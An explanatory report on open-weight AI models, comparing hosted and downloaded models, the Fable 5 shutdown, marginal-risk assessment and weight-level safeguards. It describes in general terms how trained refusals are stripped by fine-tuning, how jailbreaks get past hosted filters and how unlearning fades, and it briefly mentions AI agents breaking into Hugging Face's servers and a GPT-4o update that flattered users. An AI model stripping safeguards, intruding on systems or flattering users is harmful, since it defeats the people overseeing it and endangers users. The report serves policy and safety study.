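# Open-weight AI models: what can still be controlled once the weights are public

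## What a developer hands over, and gives up, by publishing a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they encode its knowledge and how it tends to respond. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter their copy. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and offers free or paid access through its own service, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users reach the service through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

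Publishing a model's weights makes AI more transparent and the market less concentrated, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists several reasons users have for wanting open models, including data privacy and the ability to audit and modify a model. But giving users this freedom means the developer loses control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models are hard to manage because users can switch off any safeguard that sits outside the model, retrain the model itself and pass copies on, while nobody can monitor all of this centrally or recall the copies.

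### The models, and what "open" means

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models of late 2026. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral released those of Large 4. Other major Chinese developers include Z.ai, with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek, and Alibaba, with its Qwen family. In the United States, Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Meta's Muse Spark Open and OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b are also open-weight. A company can also publish the weights of only some of its models. Alibaba released those of a mid-sized Qwen4 model in early December but kept the larger Qwen4-Max behind its API.

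How close these models come to the best hosted ones depends on the task. In Amazon's published results, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat the hosted models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. On a test of scientific work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 and Kimi 35.7. The time between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its arrival in an open-weight one is called the adaptation window because others can use it to prepare. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, put this lag at two to five months on one composite ranking, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. Amazon's figures suggest that the lag may be different for some capabilities.

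Open weights are not the same as open source, although companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can get the code and use it for any purpose. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the best-known definition, also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the data recipe. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* applies a looser test, public source code, under which Kimi is both open-weight and open source. The dispute matters to researchers who want to know what a model was trained on, but much less for misuse, because running or altering a model takes only the weights.

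The usual way to alter an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Many people fine-tune models because it needs far less data and computing power than the original training. 凤凰网 reports that developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of models they host on their own machines, where they can inspect what customers send. Customers can still tamper with models this way, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used such services.

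Safeguards can be model-level or system-level. Model-level safeguards are in the weights. They include trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge, which developers can create by data filtering, or removing chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. System-level safeguards, such as content filters, identity checks and account monitoring, run around the model. They are part of the deployment context, which is everything around a model in use, including the interface, the tools and the setting in which its output has effects. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones.

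The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can remove trained refusals from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply. Tamper resistance is how much effort this removal takes, and researchers are trying to increase it. DeepSeek's risk framework of December 2026 assesses downloadable models separately from the company's website and API, and requires testing those models without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

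### One harmful request, by two routes

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. They first need an account, which gives the developer at least a contact address and often payment details. An input filter then checks the request. This filter is usually a classifier, which *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes as a small AI model that screens prompts before they reach the larger one and blocks those that look suspect. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. If the model answers, an output filter can block the answer before the user sees it. The service also logs the exchange, and the developer suspends the account if staff or automated checks find a pattern of misuse in the logs.

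Any of these steps can fail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that probably no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques users employ to get past a model's safeguards. Its stated aim with Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow in what they unlock or very expensive to find, and to detect successful ones quickly. To help detect them, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, which it admits counts against it with customers. The steps support one another. A user who gets past the filter still leaves a record, and because a jailbreak takes many requests, the provider may suspend the user before they finish.

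Now let the same person download an open-weight model and run it at home. There is no account to open with the developer. No filter screens the request unless the intruder installs one. The model may still refuse, and at that point the intruder can look for a different copy: Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The answer goes straight to the screen. Whatever log exists sits on the intruder's own disk, and the developer has no account to suspend. Of the six steps on the hosted route only the model is left, and the intruder is free to change it. (Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and such a company may run checks of its own.)

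### What becomes of each control

The table sets out eight controls that a developer has over a hosted model, and what is left of each after release.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of interface | The developer decides whether users get a chat window, an API or a narrow product, and writes the model's standing instructions | Anyone can build any interface and write other instructions |
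| Identity checks | The developer can ask for payment details or proof of affiliation before giving access | The developer can question the first downloader, but not the people who receive later copies |
| Filters | Every request passes them, and users cannot reach them | The developer can supply them as an extra, and users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can log use and search for misuse | The developer sees download counts and little else |
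| Usage limits | The developer caps requests per account | The user's hardware and electricity bill set the limit |
| Patches | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | The developer publishes a new version, and users decide whether to take it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end all access within hours | The developer can stop its own downloads, but existing copies go on working |
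| Licence terms | A user who breaks them can lose the account | The developer has to discover the breach and go to law |

The interface determines how much skill a user needs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that release alone is a poor guide to risk, because most people may be unable to use a model in practice even if anyone can download it. A good interface makes the model usable by more people, including malicious ones. The paper's example is the deepfake app, which puts a simple, single-purpose interface on top of an image model. People with no technical knowledge, some of them minors, use such apps to make sexual images of others without consent. A developer that hosts its own image model can decline to offer such an app, but once the weights are public, it cannot stop someone else from building one.

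A developer that hosts its model can check users' identities and give different people different safeguards, which a developer that publishes the weights cannot do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, both from November 2026, share an underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A verified security team can therefore get help that a stranger cannot. A developer that publishes weights gives everyone the same file, so it has to choose one set of safeguards, knowing that users can remove them.

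Filters shipped with an open-weight model won't stop a determined attacker, but they are still useful. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that users can trivially disable filters, but still recommends shipping them with the weights, since they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and save work for companies that build products on the model. Filters that users can't remove can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the guardrails on hosted Claude models blocked Hugging Face's investigators because their reverse engineering looked like an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

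The loss of monitoring may be the most serious, because it limits what anyone can know about the other losses. When people used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, Anthropic found the accounts, banned and reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The publisher of an open-weight model would probably never have learned of such use. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands, often across borders, and are modified and redistributed at each step. Anyone in the chain can introduce harmful behaviour, and it is hard to establish afterwards who did. This lack of visibility also makes it hard for researchers to measure how much harm the models do.

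A lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are harmless, because investigators mostly learn of misuse when its products surface. Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are one example. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tool for making them. Some people also reasonably defend the loss of oversight on privacy grounds. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance and the exposure of sensitive data among the drawbacks of hosted APIs, and a hospital or law firm may want a local model because no outside company can read its requests.

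Hardware costs still limit how much people can use a model after its weights are public. On a hosted service, the developer can cap the number of requests from one account, which slows anyone trying to run thousands of attempts. Someone running the model locally has no such cap but has to pay for the machines. For DeepSeek v3, one of the strongest open-weight models in early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the price of the recommended graphics processors at about $256,000, before servers and electricity. That would deter most individuals, but DeepSeek's small distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger one, ran on a personal computer.

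### Fixing a model and taking it back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation after the release found that the new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which fixed the problem for every user. If testers had found the same faults in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year, the company could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already in use. Casper and colleagues, who draw this comparison, report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

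The UK AI Security Institute says that stopping downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model, and that a developer can make the old version obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. How much this achieves depends on how quickly the developer acts. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, showed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 less than a month after its release on 4 September 2026. Some of those will be repeat downloads by the same users, but if a flaw takes a month to find, many users will already have copies of the model. Users may also have good reason to keep the old version, since a product built on a model can break when the model changes, and one attraction of running a model locally is that it won't change without notice.

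A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model worldwide, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and it announced the shutdown the same day. The government lifted the controls on Mythos two weeks later and those on Fable a few days after that.

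No publisher of open weights could have carried out this shutdown. A similar directive would have bound the publisher, but everyone with a copy could have kept using the model. Yet the episode does little to recommend central control. The shutdown was total because the identity checks were too coarse to allow a narrower one, and it cut off a customer base that Anthropic numbers in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic also disputed the reason for it. The company understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak that exposed software flaws, and replied that other publicly available models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, and anyone who wants to publish weights can make it too.

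Kahn reports that the shutdown made businesses, especially in Europe, wary of relying on American hosted models for anything essential, and that many more American companies began to talk about open models. Open models appeal to these customers mainly because the developer cannot withdraw them. A publisher probably cannot offer honest customers that assurance without also offering it to everyone else.

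Licence terms still apply after the weights are published, at least on paper. Some developers use Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions, while Z.ai wrote its own for GLM-5.3. A licence that forbids particular uses is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out discrimination against any group of people or field of activity. Meta's licence for Llama, its earlier family of open-weight models, excluded military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had used Llama anyway. A hosted service could have closed the researchers' account for such a breach. Meta could say that the use was unauthorised, but it had no account to close, and suing military researchers in China was not realistic. The terms carry more weight with established companies, which have assets and a reputation to protect but were already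 the users least likely to cause harm.

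## Does it follow that the model is the only point of control?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has little left outside the model except licence terms and appeals to its users. It is tempting to conclude that everything now depends on the weights. If so, governments should concentrate on how developers train models and whether they publish them, because effort spent further downstream will achieve little. The argument runs:

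1. Once the weights are public, the developer loses every system-level safeguard.
2. Only the safeguards in the weights travel with the model.
3. So the model's properties are the only control the developer has.
4. So the model's properties are the only thing anyone can control.
5. So a published model is only as safe as its weights.

### From "the developer" to "anyone"

The developer loses nearly, but not quite, every system-level safeguard. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people run open-weight models on their own machines, on general cloud services, or on services that specialise in hosting models, such as Together and Amazon Bedrock. The developer sees none of this use by default. But a specialised host knows which models it runs, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. This monitoring would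 miss anyone who can afford to run the model elsewhere.

The developer also has choices that don't concern the weights themselves, but it has to make them before release: whether to publish, when, and who gets access first. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of staged release. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. So the third step is roughly right about the period after release, but it leaves out the decisions that come before.

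The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because the first three are about what the developer can do and the fourth is about what anyone can do. An email provider still controls its own servers after a developer loses control of its model, and it can scan a message without knowing which model wrote it. A bank can hold a suspicious payment whether or not AI helped the fraudster. Email delivery and payment are examples of chokepoints, which are stages that many users must pass through to cause harm with a published model and that someone can control.

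This mistake is easy to make because the phrase "the only control left" doesn't specify whose control is meant. Tse and colleagues write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". Elsewhere in the same framework, they describe the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining means of checking customers and monitoring use. Both statements can be true if the first is about what the developer put in place and the second is about what others can do. A reader who sees only the first could easily conclude that platforms don't matter.

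*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, is more pessimistic. It says users can easily remove the safeguards in the weights as well, and finds no proposal for dealing with the growing threats from open models except something like global surveillance. It overlooks much narrower measures, such as fraud checks and email filters, which don't require surveillance of people who run models.

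We also can't assume that other people's controls are good enough. A platform that can block something may not do so, because it doesn't know about the problem or gains nothing from acting. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. To reduce these, the developers of open models would have to coordinate with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share image models, and there is no guarantee that they will.

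### Whether safety is in the model at all

The final step, that a published model is only as safe as its weights, assumes that weights can be safe or unsafe in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this assumption for both hosted and open-weight models in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

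Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their small-scale tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of such an email is usually harmless. It might mention an urgent deadline on a project the recipient is working on and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including legitimate ones for a marketing department.

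This is a different problem from jailbreaking. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but a criminal who asks for an ordinary email doesn't need one, so the model's safeguards can work as designed without stopping the crime. Disinformation poses a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false information did. Someone could ask even a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries, then add misleading context.

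The table applies their reasoning to five kinds of request.

| Request | What the model would need to know | What it would cost to refuse all such requests |
|---|---|---|
| An email that will be used for phishing | What is behind the link | Ordinary email writing, including marketing |
| A news summary that will be used to mislead | What context the user will add | Accurate summaries |
| An essay that a student will hand in as homework | Whether the text is coursework | Most help with writing |
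| A sexual image of a real person | Whether the person consented | All intimate imagery, a cost that many developers accept |
| Child sexual abuse material | Nothing more, since the content is harmful in any setting | No legitimate use |

The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow include memorised copyrighted text and child sexual abuse material. They think developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers still consider refusing all nudity a worthwhile trade-off, because it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing all emails would. The value of a model-level safeguard therefore depends partly on how many legitimate requests it blocks.

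Claude's guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigators as they worked on the July 2026 attack. An analysis of malicious code can help either an attacker or a victim, and the model lacked the context to distinguish reliably between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses have been around for a couple of decades, and they work on phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. These defences place a burden on people other than the developer. For example, everyone has to change how they judge what they see online now that any photograph or video could be synthetic. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, but say that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

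Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when a harmful request looks the same as a harmless one. It may apply less well to agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent that sets up a fake web page, writes the phishing email and collects the passwords has most of the context that a model writing a single email lacks. Refusals by the agent could work, at least on a hosted service, although a criminal could still divide the job into innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mainly to misuse. They think it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely too heavily on it for legal or medical advice, since its error rate is part of the problem. For accidents, they note that others had already argued for examining the whole system.

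Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objected to their blanket claim. He argued that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the setting, and that each case requires a careful choice. The disagreement is smaller than it appears from the two titles, since Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that aligning and testing models is not useless.

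O'Keefe's more modest position seems right, and open-weight models give a further reason for it. Refusals fail when context is missing because they depend on the model judging what the user intends. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't depend on that judgement. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't help with it, however innocent the request looks, unless the user supplies the missing information. The phishing objection therefore largely doesn't apply to data filtering, although filtering also takes the knowledge away from honest users.

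Researchers who favour openness have since put the point less absolutely. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists and says there is growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. Kapoor co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for his view. The paper also calls the safety of the base model crucial and recommends that companies consult safety tests before choosing one. It pays particular attention to companies that build products on open models. Hosted models usually come with content filters, but a company using open weights often has to assemble its own from tools that don't work well together.

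### One premise, two opposite policies

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no developer can make a capable general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, and they therefore doubt that publishing weights makes much difference to safety. If refusals can't stop phishing on a hosted service either, society needs downstream defences anyway, such as email filters and fraud checks, and these will work against both hosted and open-weight models. On this view, developers can keep publishing weights while everyone else strengthens those defences.

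Someone else could accept the same premise and conclude that developers should keep their most capable models to themselves. If no safeguard in the weights can prevent misuse, the safeguards around the model become more valuable, and developers permanently give those up when they publish the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves provide much of the argument for this. They call query monitoring a notable advantage of closed models and explain why it is easier than building safety into the model. A model has to judge one request at a time, whereas an analyst can look at hundreds from the same account and wait until an attack makes their purpose clear. The fear of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people.

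In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. Anthropic has banned accounts over possible biological weapons work, which shows that monitoring catches some misuse but not how much it misses. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would restore some of the monitoring lost when weights are released, but only for users who depend on a host.

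So the claim that safety isn't a model property can't settle whether to publish the weights. That depends on how much misuse hosting prevents, how well the later defences work and what attackers could do without the new model. These are questions of fact, and the answers can differ between kinds of misuse.

### Six steps for working out what a release adds

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues drew up a framework for assessing the marginal risk of a release. The paper's 25 authors include Narayanan and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have an interest in open models, but the method doesn't favour either side. They apply its six steps to sexual images altered or generated without the subject's consent:

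1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts name the misuse, who would commit it and how. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** People made such images with Photoshop long before generative AI, and users of one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
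3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across several of them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** People can fine-tune an open model to make images of one particular person, and once they share the result, others need little skill to use it. Developers of hosted models can enforce guardrails against this. Journalists and others have documented real victims.
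5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Platforms can still remove models that someone has tailored for this purpose, as well as the images themselves.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released, and some will share the results on small or encrypted platforms.

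Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences look hard to build. But they rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Attackers already had tools for these searches, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for them. Hosting would not obviously help, because defenders also look for flaws and a provider would struggle to tell them from attackers. That assessment dates from early 2024, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the assumption about defenders' access needs checking again for each new generation of models.

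When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. One, for example, had shown that a language model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the public internet. An incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that publishing weights increases the risk.

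The framework has acknowledged limits. It doesn't compare the risks of a release with its benefits, or include what society loses if the developer keeps the model private. It also can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet, and this matters more for open weights than for hosted models because the developer can't take back weights it has released.

### A worked example with invented numbers

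A simple formula helps explain why people who agree about a model can disagree about releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues don't offer one, and the numbers here are invented.

Harmful outcomes = attempts × share who get the model's help × share who pass later barriers

After getting the model's help, an attacker still has to overcome later barriers, such as a spam filter, a bank's fraud check or a lack of materials. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. If the developer hosts it, filters and account checks stop all but 200 of them, but if the weights are public, all 1,000 get help.

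| Share who pass later barriers | Harmful outcomes, hosted | Harmful outcomes, open | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 400 |

Release multiplies the harm by five in every row because it changes only the share of people who get help. The number of extra harmful outcomes depends heavily on the barriers, ranging from 8 when they stop 99% of attackers to 400 when they stop half. Opponents of release can therefore accurately cite a fivefold increase in harm, and supporters who believe the barriers are strong can just as accurately cite eight extra cases.

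The figures also show how much people other than the developer can do to reduce harm. An open model with strong barriers leads to 10 harmful outcomes, compared with 100 for a hosted model with weak barriers. To cancel out the effect of release, the share of attackers who get past the barriers has to fall to a fifth of what it was. If it was 50%, cutting it to 10% brings the open model's total back down to 100. Hosting still helps at every level of barrier, and a hosted model with strong barriers has the lowest total.

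Assuming that everyone gets help from an open model probably overstates the problem, because some people lack the hardware or the skill, but perhaps not by much. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users don't have to do it themselves.

The formula also leaves out any harm done by the 800 people whom the hosted service turns away, some of whom would carry on with a search engine or older software. If 0.5% of the 800 succeeded, the hosted total in the first row would rise from 2 harmful outcomes to 6, and release would add 4 rather than 8.

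If an equally capable open model already exists, those 800 people can use that one. All 1,000 get help whatever the developer decides, so publishing a second model adds nothing, however weak the barriers are. This is the best argument for publishing a model that only matches what is already available. It holds only if the older model is as good for the particular misuse and as cheap and easy to run, and if the new release doesn't attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

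The same comparison can mislead when developers repeat it. Suppose there are 100 harmful outcomes at the start, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the total by 10%. Each developer can say that its model added little, but after ten releases the total is about 259. Tse and colleagues warn of this cumulative increase and recommend that developers also review the overall trend periodically. Rules that allow a release because it resembles existing models need some protection against such an increase.

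The example changes most if the model itself helps people past the later barriers. So far the example has assumed that the same share of people pass whichever model they use. But a more capable model might help an attacker write messages that spam filters miss, or explain how to do a practical step that used to require experience. If it raised the share who pass from 1% to 50%, the case would move from the top row of the table to the bottom one, even if no one had weakened a barrier. Harmful outcomes would rise from 2 to 100 for the hosted model and from 10 to 500 for the open one. Evidence that a barrier stopped people using last year's models is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will stop people using this year's.

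Tse and colleagues reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They judge a release by what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and who might cause harm with it, and they compare these factors with how much harm society can withstand. So a model with the same capabilities may be acceptable to release in one society or period but not in another.

### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's answer

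The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia's copy of the letter (2026) lists 25 signatories, but by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

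The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets many more people find flaws and develop safeguards. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms" rather than rest on an assumption that closed systems are safer.

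In terms of the worked example, the signatories claim that open models strengthen the later barriers. If defenders used an open model to cut the share of attackers who get through from 50% to 10%, they would cancel out the effect of release, and any further improvement would leave society better off. The letter contains no measurements showing that this happens. The signatories rely mainly on the history of open-source software, where publishing the code has let many people find and repair faults. Extending this argument to cybersecurity tools has some support. François and colleagues cite officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who say security specialists generally agree that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it harms them.

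But the comparison with software has limits. Fixing a fault in open-source code makes users who install the update safer. If researchers discover that an open-weight model can help criminals, the developer can publish a safer version, but criminals have every reason to keep the old one. Even a technology that helps defenders more than attackers can increase risk when everyone has it, as O'Keefe argued in a second post in May 2024. For instance, a small hospital with no security staff might gain nothing from a new defensive tool while facing attackers who have learned to use it.

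Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks capable open-weight models may be riskier than hosted ones because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since most of those likely to misuse them aren't legitimate American businesses.

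Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He also rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He expects biology in particular to favour attackers.

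Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Axios reports that the White House adviser David Sacks and others responded to its refusal to sign by accusing it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models, a more immediate worry for the signatories, and considers the attempt reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a good reason to ask both for evidence.

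Neither side believes the weights are the only thing left to control. The signatories rely on defenders, and Amodei wants governments to control chips and require tests. They disagree about whether open models strengthen defences or attacks more, and Amodei says rigorous testing before release should decide such questions. Testing can show what a model is able to do and how much it helps people with a difficult task, but not how many attackers an email filter or fraud check will stop, so someone also has to measure the defences.

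## Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer has to build any lasting limits into a model before anyone else gets a copy. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, try to erase knowledge the model has already learned, prepare the weights to resist later changes, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Data filtering mostly takes place in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict a huge amount of text. The other methods usually come afterwards, in shorter rounds of training that teach the model to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants.

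Researchers measure tamper resistance by fine-tuning a protected model on material it should know little about and recording how much training brings the ability back. They measure the training in steps, each of which updates the weights once on a small batch of text, or in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most experiments replace dangerous knowledge with a harmless subject, such as general medicine. The counts are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how hard it would be to cause harm.

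### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it when raters prefer a refusal to an answer. The model learns to recognise and decline such requests but retains its earlier knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as giving models abilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training as bringing those abilities out in a usable form.

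Refusal training is cheap compared with pretraining, and its main drawback is that the model turns away some legitimate requests. It offers some protection against people who use the official copy unmodified, but very little against people who alter it. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, cites research in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals, and other research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened them. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes could therefore lose some of the safeguards without noticing, especially if it relies on safety tests of the original model.

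People who want a model without refusals rarely have to alter one themselves. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a topic from a finished model. The developer collects text on that topic and text on subjects the model should still know. A common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that processing text on the unwanted topic produces patterns of numbers inside it that are close to random noise, while other text produces the same patterns as before. Circuit breaking, a related method, turns the patterns for harmful text away from their original direction, which is intended to scramble the information they carry.

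These methods work reasonably well until someone alters the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, and it suppressed correct answers slightly better than data filtering did. But the effect faded quickly under fine-tuning, even on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Casper and colleagues note that developers of such defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these defences, the most durable ones withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps.

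The likely reason is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has, and more fine-tuning can undo it. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. They compared an RMU-trained model with models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove most medical text. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text, yet at 1.8 billion parameters (weights) it caught up with an ordinary model on one-thirteenth of the tokens that the most resistant filtered model needed. RMU also lost resistance faster than filtering as models grew, which is a bad sign for the far larger models that companies now publish.

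### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model to resist later alteration. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, checks how much of the unwanted ability returns, and adjusts the weights so that the same fine-tuning restores less of it next time. If this works, an attacker needs much more data and computing time to get the ability back.

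Safeguards built into the weights haven't worked well so far. The UK AI Security Institute says that anyone can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper, who works on these methods, says they withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, one of the best-known methods, because it was expensive and delicate to run and because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

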